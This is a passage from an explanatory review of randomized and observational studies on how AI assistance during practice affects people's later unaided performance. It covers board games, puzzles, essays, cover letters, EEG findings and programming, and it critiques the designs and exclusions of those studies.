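In two other studies from 2026, people practiced and then took a test without AI in the same session. In a board-game study, people who had AI during practice did much better than those without it, but about the same afterwards. In the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, people who had practiced with cheap AI help were as accurate afterwards as people who had practiced without AI, but slower. Both studies show why it is important to check which comparisons the researchers randomized.

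In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had people finish partly played games of Othello against a computer. The player with more of the 64 discs at the end wins. One group of 111 people could consult GPT-5.5, which the researchers had supplied with the best next move, and another 100 people played without AI. The AI group finished the first game with an average of 27.3 discs, compared with 21.5 for the group without AI. Both groups then finished two new partly played games without AI, and the AI group averaged only 0.25 discs more (95% confidence interval −0.58 to +1.09).

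That interval runs from a loss of about 0.2 SD to a gain of about 0.35 SD. It includes a loss about as large as the one in the second fractions experiment, so the Othello result does not contradict that experiment. Even so, the AI group rated its success in the unaided games higher than the other group rated its own.

Li and colleagues do not report assigning people to these two groups at random. They recruited both groups in the same way but described the study differently to each, and only the AI group had to send at least five messages. People who disliked chatting with an AI therefore had a reason to leave the AI group but not the other. The comparison is informative, but weaker than one with random assignment.

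An earlier part of the study used the game Connect Four and had no group without AI. The researchers also dropped 26 people who never messaged the assistant. Excluding them is reasonable for studying conversations, but in an experiment on the effect of access it would remove people who were offered the AI and chose not to use it.

The study's main findings are correlations. In Othello, people who more often asked for the next move did better with AI and worse without it, while people who more often explained their thinking did better alone. Players chose how to talk to the AI, and those who explained their thinking may have been paying more attention to the board. The researchers also ran a controlled test of the AI by rewording players' messages and replaying them. Changing a question about a particular move into a request for a good move raised the share of replies that named the best move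 from 46% to 94%. This shows that wording affects the help people get, but not that it affects what they learn.

Wu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to no AI, cheap AI or expensive AI for the 20-minute middle period. Participants earned one point for each puzzle they solved, and asking the AI for an object's position cost 0.1 points in the cheap group and 0.18 in the expensive group. The points were worth money, and participants also earned $0.18 for each puzzle they solved on the final unaided test, up to a limit.

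On that test, the three groups placed about the same number of objects correctly. But the cheap-AI group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the no-AI group and 87 for the expensive-AI group. The difference between cheap AI and no AI is roughly half a standard deviation, and an experiment that measured only accuracy would have missed it. Paying for correct answers may have kept people working on each puzzle until they got it right, so those with weaker skills took longer instead of skipping more puzzles. This is only a guess, because the tasks and the kind of help also differed from those in the fractions experiments.

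Participants chose whether to ask for help, and 33 of the 82 who could have asked never did, so two of the findings are not randomized comparisons. One is that scores from the AI period overstated people's later unaided scores. The other is that people who spent more of their time working before asking for help improved more. This second relationship was modest, and it became less certain when Wu and colleagues accounted for each person's group.

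Their exclusions also affected the groups differently. They removed 26 of the original 150 people, including 8 whose accounts of their AI use did not match the computer's records. Only people offered AI could fail this check. Those 8 equal about a tenth of the 82 people who remained in the two AI groups, and if they were careless participants, removing them would have made those groups look slightly better on the final test.

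## Separating study time from study quality in writing tasks

AI can change how long people study as well as how much they learn per minute. Anyone designing an experiment therefore has to decide whether to fix the study time or let participants stop when they like, and the choice can reverse the result. In the simplest terms:

learning = time spent × learning per unit of time

Suppose a student normally spends an hour on an assignment, and AI cuts this to 40 minutes. To learn as much as before, the student has to learn 50% more per minute (60 ÷ 40 = 1.5). If learning per minute rises by only 28%, the student learns about 15% less than before (40/60 × 1.28 ≈ 0.85). In an experiment that kept everyone working for the full hour, the same tool would have increased learning by 28%.

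Both designs are legitimate. A teacher planning a supervised lesson needs to know how AI affects what students learn in an hour of study, while one setting homework needs to know the combined effect, including any time that students save and spend on something else.

### A fixed 35 minutes

Contractor and Reyes kept the time roughly fixed. Their 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing, starting from a short introductory article, and to write an essay of about 500 words. Students in the AI rooms had a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o open on their computers. All students could use ordinary websites.

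Students earned lottery tickets for correct test answers and for the quality of their essays. They had little reason to hurry, because they could not leave during the first 50 minutes of the session. Both groups spent an average of about 32.5 minutes studying and writing.

The table shows the effect of access to AI. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if access had no effect.

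| | Effect of access | In SDs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test straight after studying, no AI | +7.2 percentage points | +0.28 | 0.021 |
| Test a week later, no AI | +3.9 percentage points | +0.21 | 0.068 |
| Essay written while studying, AI allowed | +0.45 points out of 10 | +0.34 | 0.024 |
| Essay written a week later, no AI | +0.33 points out of 10 | +0.24 | 0.083 |

The first essay is poor evidence of learning, because ChatGPT wrote some of it. A program that detects AI-written text flagged 22 percentage points more of the AI group's writing than of the control group's. This difference disappeared in the second essay, so the gain of 0.24 SD should reflect what students could do on their own. They had not known that more tests were coming, and none reported studying for them. The results after a week are encouraging but fairly weak, with a 95% confidence interval for the later test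 of about −0.01 to +0.44 SD.

Some of the immediate test gain came from cheating. The rules banned outside help during the test, but students who had just used ChatGPT were more likely to break them. Proctors caught 3% of the control group cheating, and the rate was about 6 percentage points higher in the AI group (p = 0.076). In a later survey, 1% of the control group admitted using forbidden resources, and the rate was about 10 points higher in the AI group (p = 0.003). Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for 1.2 to 1.6 points of the 7.2-point gain.

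Excluding students caught by proctors reduces the effect from 0.28 to 0.24 SD, and excluding those who confessed reduces it to 0.15. These smaller estimates have the same problem as the screening in the first fractions experiment, because excluding students who cheated removes more people from one group than the other. On the test a week later, nobody reported breaking the rules or was seen doing so, which makes cheating less of a concern, although the result is less certain.

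The estimates have also changed between drafts of the paper, which all use the same students. Contractor and Reyes put the immediate test gain at 0.25 SD in March 2026 and 0.28 SD in October, a trivial change. The other results changed more. In the July draft, Contractor and Reyes reported a test gain of 5.1 points after a week, rather than 3.9, and described the improvement in the AI-assisted essays as small and imprecise. The immediate test gain therefore deserves more confidence than the essay results.

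Contractor and Reyes call their findings a proof of concept and do not conclude that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall. Their main reason is that students in the laboratory had little else to do with their time, whereas students working in their own rooms can use AI to finish sooner.

### Why tutoring raises knowledge and delegation lowers it

Students with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes built a mathematical model to explain how this could raise test scores, and when AI would lower them instead. In the model, a student gains knowledge *K* from effort on research, *r*, and effort on writing, *w*:

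K = θr·r + θw·w

θr and θw are the amounts of knowledge that each unit of effort produces. Essay quality is *w* + φ*K*, so it depends on the writing itself and on how much of the student's knowledge shows. The student values both knowledge and a good essay, but each extra unit of effort is more tiring than the last.

Suppose every constant in the model equals 1, as in Contractor and Reyes's illustration. The cost of effort is then *r*²/2 + *w*²/2, so the next bit of research costs *r* and the next bit of writing costs *w*. The student keeps working until the cost of a little more effort equals its benefit.

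1. **Without AI.** A unit of research produces one unit of knowledge. This is worth 1 for its own sake and another 1 because it improves the essay, so the student does research until *r* = 2. A unit of writing has the same two benefits and also improves the essay directly, so *w* = 3. Knowledge is 2 + 3 = 5.
2. **With AI as a tutor.** Suppose that good explanations raise θr from 1 to 1.5. Each unit of research is now worth 3, so the student does more of it, and *r* = 3. Writing stays at 3. Knowledge rises to 1.5 × 3 + 3 = 7.5, because the student learns more from each unit of research and also does more research.
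3. **With AI writing the essay.** The student's own work no longer affects the essay, so a unit of research or of writing (taking notes, for example) is worth only 1. Both kinds of effort fall to 1, and knowledge falls to 2.
4. **With AI doing both.** Research is worth 1.5 a unit, so *r* = 1.5 and *w* = 1. Knowledge is 1.5 × 1.5 + 1 = 3.25, which is still less than the student would have learned without AI.

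With these numbers, tutoring would have to double what students learn from each unit of research for someone who delegated the essay to learn as much as someone without AI.

The model also covers the decision to delegate. Without AI, the student in this example writes an essay of quality 8. Delegating is worthwhile once the AI's essay reaches quality 5.5, because the saved effort makes up for a worse essay and less knowledge. If the saved time is itself worth 2 to the student, an essay of quality 3.5 is enough. Saved time was worth very little in the laboratory, so the experiment probably produced less delegation than ordinary homework would.

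The model helps organize the argument, but the test results do not confirm it, because Contractor and Reyes designed it to fit those results. They also assume that AI tutoring never makes research less productive, although a chatbot can give a confusing or false explanation. They offer one further check. If the model is right, students who had ChatGPT do the writing should lose their advantage once they no longer have it. Those students' essays were 1.5 SD better than the control group's in the first session and 0.14 SD worse a week later. However, the group had only seven students, who had chosen to use ChatGPT that way. The share of AI users placed in this category also fell from 32% in the July draft to 9% in the October draft.

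### What happens when people can stop early

The experiment's results suggest roughly how much less time students could spend studying with AI before they learned less than the control group. The control group's test scores rose from 30.6% before studying to 56.3% afterwards, a gain of 25.7 points. Access to AI increased that gain by 7.2 points, or 28%. At this rate, AI users would match the control group's gain if they stopped 22% sooner, after about 27 minutes instead of 35. The results a week later imply that they could stop only about 17% sooner.

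The time people save with AI varies a lot. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), writers with AI took 18.6 minutes on average and those without took 20.6, a saving of 10%. The experiment rewarded either originality or technical quality, which probably discouraged people from handing in the first thing the AI produced. Noy and Zhang's professionals saved 40%. If learning per minute rose by 28% in both cases, people would learn about 16% more in total with the 10% saving and 23% less with the 40% saving.

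This calculation assumes that every minute teaches the same amount. The last ten minutes of study probably often teach less than the first ten, in which case stopping early would do less harm. Extra time may also help people more if they begin without AI. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied how long people had for an essay and when they could use a chatbot. Having enough time greatly improved later recall among people who started without the chatbot, but not among those who had it from the beginning.

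Outside the laboratory, the best evidence on free study time comes from mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, by Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, uses ALEKS records to show that college students spent 26.9% less time learning to solve word problems. It also examines later tests. On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. A student who would otherwise have got 60% right would get about 53%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from a 2% to a 44% fall. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, presumably because students could ask a chatbot.

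This pattern is hard to explain without AI. But the test data came from a separate set of records, so nobody can match a student's shorter study time to that student's later score. Students may have learned less because they studied for less time, because they spent that time copying, or both, and the records cannot separate these effects. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary schools by Strömberg and colleagues, which found that the exam loss from AI was concentrated among students who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as other students scored the same as they did. This suggests that lost time matters, although students who rush may differ in other ways.

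Saving time on one task can also make the next one take longer. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) had people write an essay about the four-day working week at their own pace, then judge eight AI-written passages about the same sources without AI help. For some participants, the chatbot would not write text until they had stated a position and a supporting argument. These participants spent longer on the essay than people with an ordinary chatbot but less time judging the passages, and their total time was not significantly different. Timing only the essay would have suggested that the restriction slowed people down.

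The second task measured something close to evaluation skill. Across all groups, the 398 participants identified only 49% of the flawed passages. The experiment had no pretest or delayed test, so it cannot show whether anyone's judgement improved.

### Learning from an example

In Contractor and Reyes's model, students who let AI do the writing learn less because they do less. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, found a case in which people learned more despite doing less. Participants recruited online edited a badly written cover letter as a pretest, then took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as "less is more". They practised on another letter, then had seven minutes to rewrite a new one without AI.

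In the first experiment, 2,238 people practised with an AI tool that rewrote text according to the five principles, practised alone, or did not practise. People with the tool typed far less and practised for an average of 3.7 minutes, compared with 4.2 minutes for those who practised alone, but they scored 0.38 SD higher on the unaided test. The next day, when 87% of participants returned, the gap was 0.41 SD.

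The next day, people who had practised alone did only 0.05 SD better than those who had not practised at all, a difference chance could easily produce. AI therefore had almost no learning to displace. Four minutes of editing may not teach people much unless they can see what a better letter looks like.

A later experiment with 2,003 people tested this explanation by giving one group an AI-revised letter to read and nothing to edit. This group spent about three minutes less on the practice stage than people who practised alone, but scored 0.37 SD higher on the test. People who practised with the AI tool scored 0.34 SD higher than those who practised alone. Both advantages were about the same a day later among those who took the follow-up. The benefit seems to have come from the example, so a printed letter of the same quality might have worked as well.

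Lira and colleagues also compared AI with other sources of help in an experiment where 2,997 people wrote a practice letter alone and came back the next day to improve it. Some used the AI tool, some searched Google for examples and tips, and some received comments and a rewritten letter from professional editors, who had 25 years of experience on average. On the unaided test, the AI group scored 0.46 SD higher than the Google group and 0.20 SD higher than the editor group.

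The advantage over the editors depends on how the researchers scored the letters. GPT-4o rated each letter on the same five principles that the AI tool applied. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of two human raters, and a different AI judge gave similar results. But when other people read pairs of letters and chose which applicant to interview, letters from the AI and editor groups did equally well. In the first experiment, these readers preferred letters by people who had practised with AI to those by people who had practised alone, by 54% to 50%. People who practised with AI probably learned to write better cover letters, but the benefit to a job applicant looks smaller than the scores suggest.

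Even the people who practised alone saw one AI-generated suggestion for improving their letter before the test. This may have made the difference between the groups smaller.

A finished cover letter shows most of what the learner needs to know, such as where to cut and how to lay out the page, whereas the answer to a fractions problem does not show how to get it. This difference could explain why copying harmed the Turkish students while reading an AI's letter helped the participants in Lira and colleagues' study. The researchers similarly warn that their results may not apply to mathematics or programming. The results may not apply to longer writing either, because much of the work is deciding what to argue, and a polished essay does not show how its writer made those decisions.

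### What the brain-activity study can support

The most famous experiment on AI and writing provides much weaker evidence about learning. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), 54 people wrote essays in three sessions while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). One group of 18 used a chatbot, another a search engine, and the third no tools. The chatbot group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how strongly signals at different electrodes are related. They also had more trouble quoting from their own essays and felt less ownership of them.

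In a fourth session, with only 18 participants, chatbot users wrote without tools and people who had worked without tools used the chatbot. The former chatbot users showed reduced connectivity in some frequency bands, which the researchers interpreted as under-engagement. They called the long-term harm "cognitive debt" and wrote that chatbot users had "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels" over four months. Chow wrote in TIME that the paper suggested chatbots could harm learning, especially for younger users, but noted the small sample. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported that other scientists warned against reading too much into the study.

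The most serious problem is the design of the fourth session. Having both groups write unaided could have shown whether earlier chatbot use had harmed anyone's writing, but the groups swapped instead. Lira and colleagues also point out that the study included no test of writing skill without AI. The study therefore cannot show that the chatbot users had become worse writers or had learned less than anyone else.

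Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, raise several other objections:

- **Sample size.** They calculate that a study of this kind would need about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Some comparisons of essay topics used only two to four essays per group.
- **Statistics.** The researchers ran up to 1,000 analyses of the EEG data without explaining clearly how they chose them or corrected for chance findings.
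- **Familiar topics.** People in the fourth session wrote on topics they had already written about. No group kept the same tool and repeated a topic, so familiarity could have affected the results.
- **Time pressure.** Participants reported being short of time, which may have made them rely on the chatbot more than they normally would.

Stanković and colleagues also doubt the paper's interpretation of the brain measurements. Lower connectivity could reflect a different strategy or a different focus of attention. Even if it reflects less effort, that would be unsurprising while a chatbot is writing the essay. Lira and colleagues' participants also put in less effort, yet they learned more.

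The quoting result is the study's closest thing to a memory test, and it probably shows that people remember less of a text they did not write. But quoting a sentence is different from understanding an argument or being able to write another one. The search-engine group also quoted about as well as the group without tools, which does not fit the idea that relying on any outside tool builds up cognitive debt.

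## Choosing what to test in programming

Programming, like writing, involves several abilities, such as producing code, following it, explaining the ideas behind it and working out why it fails. AI could affect each differently, so two experiments can disagree because the researchers tested different skills.

### Four kinds of question

The short program below uses Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code). Trio handles asynchronous code, in which a program makes progress on several tasks at once instead of finishing one before starting the next.

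```python
import trio

async def greet(name, delay):
    await trio.sleep(delay)
    print(name)

async def main():
    async with trio.open_nursery() as nursery:
        nursery.start_soon(greet, "Ann", 2)
        nursery.start_soon(greet, "Bob", 1)
    print("done")

trio.run(main)
```

The "nursery" starts the two greetings and waits for both to finish. The word `await` makes a function wait for something, here a pause of one or two seconds. The table has one invented question of each kind.

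| Skill | Sample question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Write a program that prints "Ann" after two seconds and "Bob" after one, with both waiting at the same time. | The program above |
| Reading | What does the program print, and when? | "Bob" after one second, then "Ann" after two, followed at once by "done" |
| Concepts | If one task in a nursery fails and nothing handles the error, what happens to the other tasks? | Trio cancels them and passes the error to the code that opened the nursery. |
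| Debugging | Someone deletes the word `await`, and now both names appear immediately. Why? | Without `await`, the program creates the pause but never runs it. |

Shen and Tamkin argue that people who check AI-written code mainly need the last three skills. Conceptual knowledge, for example, helps them judge whether the code uses a library properly. The program without `await` still runs and prints the right names, so a reviewer who only glanced at the output could miss the fault. Remembering exact commands matters less, because an AI or a web search can supply them. Their argument seems right, although people may get good at reading and debugging code partly by writing it.

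### An unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin tested 52 programmers, 26 with AI and 26 without. All had more than a year of Python experience, used Python at least weekly and had never used Trio. More than half reported at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic describes the group as mostly junior.

After a warm-up without AI, participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks in Trio. They first wrote a timer that printed a line every second while other functions ran, and then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions, examples and web search. The AI group also had a chat assistant, running GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a complete, correct solution on request. The researchers told everyone that a quiz would follow, but also asked them to work as fast as possible.

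Participants could not use AI on the quiz, which had 14 questions worth 27 points and covered seven Trio concepts. It tested code reading, conceptual understanding and debugging, but not code writing, because the researchers did not want small syntax errors to lower scores.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average (Cohen's d = 0.738, p = 0.01). Shen and Tamkin describe the difference as 17%, and Anthropic reports group averages of 50% and 67%, but 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15 percentage points. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 7 points, so the experiment is good evidence of some loss but leaves its size uncertain.

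Participants with AI were about two minutes faster on average, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.391). This difference probably understates the help slightly, because four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. Some AI users spent up to 11 minutes in total talking to the assistant.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading. The researchers had not planned this breakdown, and with only 14 questions, each category had just a few. Still, the pattern fits the idea that programmers learn debugging from their own errors, since the median programmer ran into three errors without AI and one with it. People without AI also saw more Trio-specific errors, such as the warning for a forgotten `await`, which the quiz also covered.

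Shen and Tamkin first ran four pilot studies. In one, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway, and in another about 25% did so despite stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to a different recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. The recordings showed people scrolling between quiz questions and using the code in one to answer another, so the researchers put the questions on separate pages.

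In the last pilot, which had 20 people, the gap was 1.7 SD, more than twice the gap in the main experiment. Many of the programmers without AI had struggled with ordinary Python syntax, so the researchers added hints about it before the main experiment. The hints may explain little of the drop, since an estimate from 20 people is very noisy.

### Six ways of using the assistant

The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six patterns:

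| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | Began with questions, then had the AI write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative debugging | Kept asking the AI to check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
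| Code with explanations | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Conceptual questions | Asked only about ideas and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

These striking differences do not come from randomized comparisons, because the researchers decided who got the assistant but participants decided how to use it. Those who asked only conceptual questions may already have known more about asynchronous code, or cared more about learning Trio. Those who kept asking the AI to fix their code may have been lost already. Anthropic also says that this analysis does not establish cause and effect. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% is an average of two people.

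The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the whole group without AI. But Shen and Tamkin called these patterns high-scoring because the people who used them did well on the quiz, and the better half of the group without AI would also have beaten that group's average. To find out whether AI is harmless when people ask for explanations, researchers would therefore have to assign people at random to different ways of using the assistant.

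Participants who typed out the AI's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it, but their quiz scores were about the same. This is only weak evidence that retyping code does not teach much, contrary to popular advice, because participants chose whether to type or paste.

### Delayed tests and coding agents

The experiment lasted about an hour, including the quiz, and nobody took a later test. Participants received a flat $150, so they had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needed it for a job. Several AI users said afterwards that they wished they had focused more on the library or the assistant's explanations.

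*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) comes closest to a replication with a delayed test. In the experiment, 55 computer science students had up to 30 minutes to solve three short problems in C. Some could use ChatGPT, and the others could use Google with its AI features switched off. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the problems and the Google group 69%. On a quiz without AI straight afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the Google group 53%. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%, a gap of 0.77 SD.

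The loss therefore lasted at least two days, and every student took the second quiz. However, the quiz mixed general programming concepts with details of the code that students had just submitted. When asked to recall a line of their own code, 85% of students without AI got it right, compared with 48% of those with ChatGPT. As with quoting from an essay, this gap may partly reflect memory of one particular program rather than knowledge of C. Both quizzes also used the same ten questions, so the delayed result is less independent of the first than it looks.

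The ChatGPT group spent an average of 16 minutes on the problems, and the other group spent 24. Bergh and Vassar treat the shorter time as a possible cause of the loss. They did not adjust for time because the tool itself changed how long people worked.

A further objection is that many people now program with coding agents instead of chat assistants. An agent edits the files itself, and the user mostly writes requests and reviews the changes. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to be worse for learning because they require even less of the user.

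In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent with 54 students, who had up to 50 minutes to build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. The comparison group was unusual because it also had AI, a chatbot that could not see the students' code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines.

The agent users built better websites in less time, but then scored more than 0.8 SD worse on 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what a given piece of it was for. But they did about as well as the chatbot users on questions about how the website would behave if a line changed. Predicting the effect of a change is arguably closer to debugging than remembering a function's name is.

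In a final task, all the students added features to their own website with only the restricted chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent earlier did slightly better. Balepur and colleagues report that this advantage reversed once they adjusted for the quality of the original website. That adjustment undoes the benefit of random assignment, since a student who built an equally good website without the agent was probably a stronger programmer to begin with. The unadjusted result is more reliable, and it shows no harm to students' ability to extend their code.

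The experiment tested understanding of one program rather than learning to program. It also compared an agent with a limited chatbot, so it cannot show how either compares with working without AI.

### Experiments that found no loss

The best-known early experiment on AI and novice programmers found a large gain in assisted performance and no clear harm to learning. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) taught Python to 69 beginners. According to Contractor and Reyes, the learners were 10 to 17 years old and attended ten sessions. During training, those who could use Codex, an early code generator from OpenAI, to write programs did 1.67 SD better than those who could not.

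On an unaided test right after the training, the Codex group scored 61.3% and the others 62.9%, a difference of 0.05 SD. A week later, the Codex group did 0.41 SD better at modifying code, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 69 learners, the uncertainty is almost 0.5 SD in either direction, so the immediate result is compatible with a loss of up to about 0.5 SD, larger than the loss in the Turkish mathematics classes.

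*AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) reports two laboratory experiments with German university students, most of whom had never used Python. Each student took a pretest of 20 coding problems, worked through a 45-minute course of explanations and exercises, and took a similar test at the end. Half could use ChatGPT during the course. Nobody could start the final test early, and each correct answer on it earned one euro.

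| | Students | Exercises solved, without and with ChatGPT | Final test out of 20, without and with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy and paste blocked | 107 | 15.1 and 16.3 | 7.9 and 9.0 |
| Copy and paste allowed | 69 | 14.3 and 18.0 | 6.8 and 8.8 |

Contractor and Reyes convert the differences in final scores into gains of 0.25 and 0.42 SD. These figures overstate ChatGPT's benefit because the students who had it also happened to score higher on both pretests. After adjusting for pretest scores and other characteristics, Lehmann and colleagues estimate gains of 0.4 questions (standard error 0.7) and 1.0 question (standard error 0.9). Neither estimate is precise enough to rule out a small loss.

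The same paper reports harm in two university programming courses, where 113 students' grades on later homework fell after they submitted code resembling ChatGPT's. The researchers did not assign ChatGPT at random, but used its outages to try to isolate its effect. More importantly here, the grades did not measure unaided performance, because the students could have used ChatGPT on the later homework too.

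*The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026) describes the largest of these experiments. Patrick Bassner's team at the Technical University of Munich gave introductory programming students a 90-minute exercise in adding up numbers using several threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. Some students had ordinary ChatGPT, some had a tutor called Iris that gave hints but withheld full solutions, and others had only traditional web resources.

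The tutor's developers published the scores in Iris' *Study Results*. Students averaged 72% on the exercise with ChatGPT, 58% with Iris and 30% without AI. All three groups then improved by about the same amount on a supervised knowledge test. Contractor and Reyes calculate that the ChatGPT group gained 0.01 SD less than the students without AI, and the Iris group 0.07 SD less. A test of code comprehension showed no significant differences either.

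With about 90 students in each group, the estimate is uncertain by roughly plus or minus 0.3 SD. A modest loss is still possible, but one as large as in the Trio experiment is unlikely. The main weakness is that Bassner and colleagues randomized 452 students but analysed only 275, excluding the rest for data quality. Uneven exclusions between groups could have distorted the comparison, as in the first fractions experiment.

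TUM's summary nevertheless describes ChatGPT as a "comfort trap" whose ease of use hides weaker learning. Students found ChatGPT easier to use and more helpful than Iris, but they did not learn detectably less with it. According to the summary, only Iris raised motivation. Iris did so significantly compared with no AI and ChatGPT did not, but the difference between the two tools could easily be due to chance.

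### What could explain the split?

The learners varied from children to professionals, but experience does not explain the results well. Two experiments, one by Bergh and Vassar and the other by Bassner and colleagues, tested students in introductory courses, and only one found a loss. In the Trio experiment, the average score was lower with AI at every level of coding experience, although the least experienced group contained only four people. In an exploratory analysis, Lehmann and colleagues found that students who did well on the pretest benefited more from ChatGPT than those who did badly. That finding gives no reason to expect a loss among experienced programmers, unless being new to Trio matters more than years of coding.

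The choice of test probably explains more. Lehmann and colleagues tested only code writing, in an editor that displayed error messages and let students try again. Shen and Tamkin did not test code writing and found the biggest loss in debugging. Balepur and colleagues provide the most direct evidence because they gave the same students both kinds of test. Students who had used the agent did worse at answering questions about their code, but not at extending it.

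But the test cannot be the whole explanation, because the Munich students showed no loss on questions about concepts and code comprehension, on a topic closely related to Trio. The Munich students without AI may have learned little from the exercise because they got so little of it done. They averaged only 30%, whereas 22 of the 26 programmers without AI finished both Trio tasks. The last Trio pilot is some evidence against this idea, since only 60% of the programmers without AI finished and they still did far better on the quiz than those with AI.

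Researchers have tested freedom to copy more directly than any other explanation for harm to learning, but experiments in programming have not supported it so far. The Munich team randomly assigned students to a chatbot that would give full solutions or a tutor that would not, and the two groups learned about the same amount. Lehmann and colleagues tested the explanation by accident, because the laboratory's software blocked copying and pasting in their first experiment and they enabled it for the second. The average number of messages to ChatGPT rose from 4.5 to 7.7, and the share asking for solutions rose from 42% to 64%. In the second experiment, students sent 42% of their requests for solutions without having tried the exercise.

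The extra copying had no detectable effect on final test scores. Among students with ChatGPT, those who could copy and paste scored 0.25 questions lower than those who could not, after adjustment, with a standard error of 0.74. This compares two experiments run three weeks apart, not randomly assigned groups, but students without ChatGPT performed similarly in both.

Lehmann and colleagues argue that copying reduced understanding, because students who could paste scored 1.4 questions lower than others who had completed the same number of exercises. But pasted answers counted as completed exercises, so the result shows, unsurprisingly, that students learn less from copying an exercise than from solving it. It doesn't show that the students who copied ended up knowing less. The course lasted 45 minutes for everyone, so those who copied had time to reach more topics. In the experiment with C,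 the students with ChatGPT finished early instead.

Two other differences may matter, but none of these experiments isolated them. Kazemitabaar's learners had to modify programs by hand during training, so even those with Codex regularly practised without it. Pay may also have affected how hard people tried to learn. Lehmann's students earned money for each correct answer on the final test, while the programmers learning Trio received the same amount regardless of their score.

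## Comparing ways of using the same AI

People who want to learn with a chatbot are often told to ask it for hints rather than answers. Much of the evidence for this advice compares people who chose different ways of using the same AI, such as the programmers who asked only conceptual questions about Trio. Researchers have to randomize how people use the AI to find out whether that causes the differences in learning. Several have done so, with mixed results.

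### What people's own choices can show

At the end of their second fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the 308 people in the AI group how they had mainly used GPT-5. The pretest figures in the table are calculated from each group's published change in score, so they may be off by a point.

| Main use of the AI | People | Pretest solved | Unaided test solved | Unaided test skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
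| Getting answers | 189 | 76% | 65% | 13% |
| Getting hints or clarification | 82 | 71% | 76% | 5% |
| None | 37 | 78% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, without AI | 277 | 76% | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints solved 11 percentage points more of the test than people who asked for answers (0.30 SD). They had done no better on the pretest, so the gap does not simply reflect better knowledge of fractions at the start. Liu and colleagues caution that the comparison is not necessarily causal, but they later describe it as showing how reliance on AI harms performance.

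The results of the 37 people who did not use the AI support this caution. They practised much as the control group did and had almost the same pretest score, yet they scored 12 points higher on the test. The AI is unlikely to have caused this difference. They were probably more determined or more confident, which the three easy pretest problems did not detect. People who asked for hints may have differed from people who asked for answers in the same way.

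Random assignment to the AI group lets us estimate only the average effect of access, which is consistent with very different effects of asking for hints and asking for answers. Suppose the control group contained the same mix of people, and that those who ignored the AI would have scored 89% without access to it. Then the results could mean that asking for answers lowered scores by about 10 points and asking for hints had no effect. They are equally consistent with both lowering scores by about 7 points, if the people who asked for hints would have done better anyway. Teaching everyone to ask for hints would help a lot in the first case and not at all in the second.

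An experiment can tell these apart by giving everyone the same AI and randomly varying the instructions, the timing of help or the feedback people get on their requests. Researchers can't force anyone to think about a hint, so they measure the effect of offering guidance, just as earlier experiments measured the effect of offering AI. They need a separate check on whether people's behaviour changed.

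### Telling people what to ask

The largest effect comes from a small experiment with undergraduates who had never studied construction. In *The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), all the students read the same introductory slides online and then reviewed the material in one of three ways. Some reread the slides. Others asked their own questions of a chatbot that drew on the course materials. The rest used the same chatbot but had to make five set requests about each topic they chose: the core meaning of a concept, its two or three key points, a real-world example, a similar concept that students confuse it with, and the most important misconception about it.

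On a test without AI, marked out of 27, the students who made the set requests averaged 18.9. Those who asked their own questions averaged 15.7, hardly more than the 15.4 of those who reread the slides. The two chatbot groups differed by 0.78 SD, but with about 30 students in each, the true difference could be from roughly 0.3 to 1.3 SD.

Hou and colleagues found a significant difference across the three groups only on the open-ended questions, and they conclude that the set requests helped with explanation and reasoning but had little effect on recall. The group averages do not really support this distinction, because on both the open-ended and the multiple-choice questions, students who made the set requests scored about 0.6 SD higher than those who asked their own questions.

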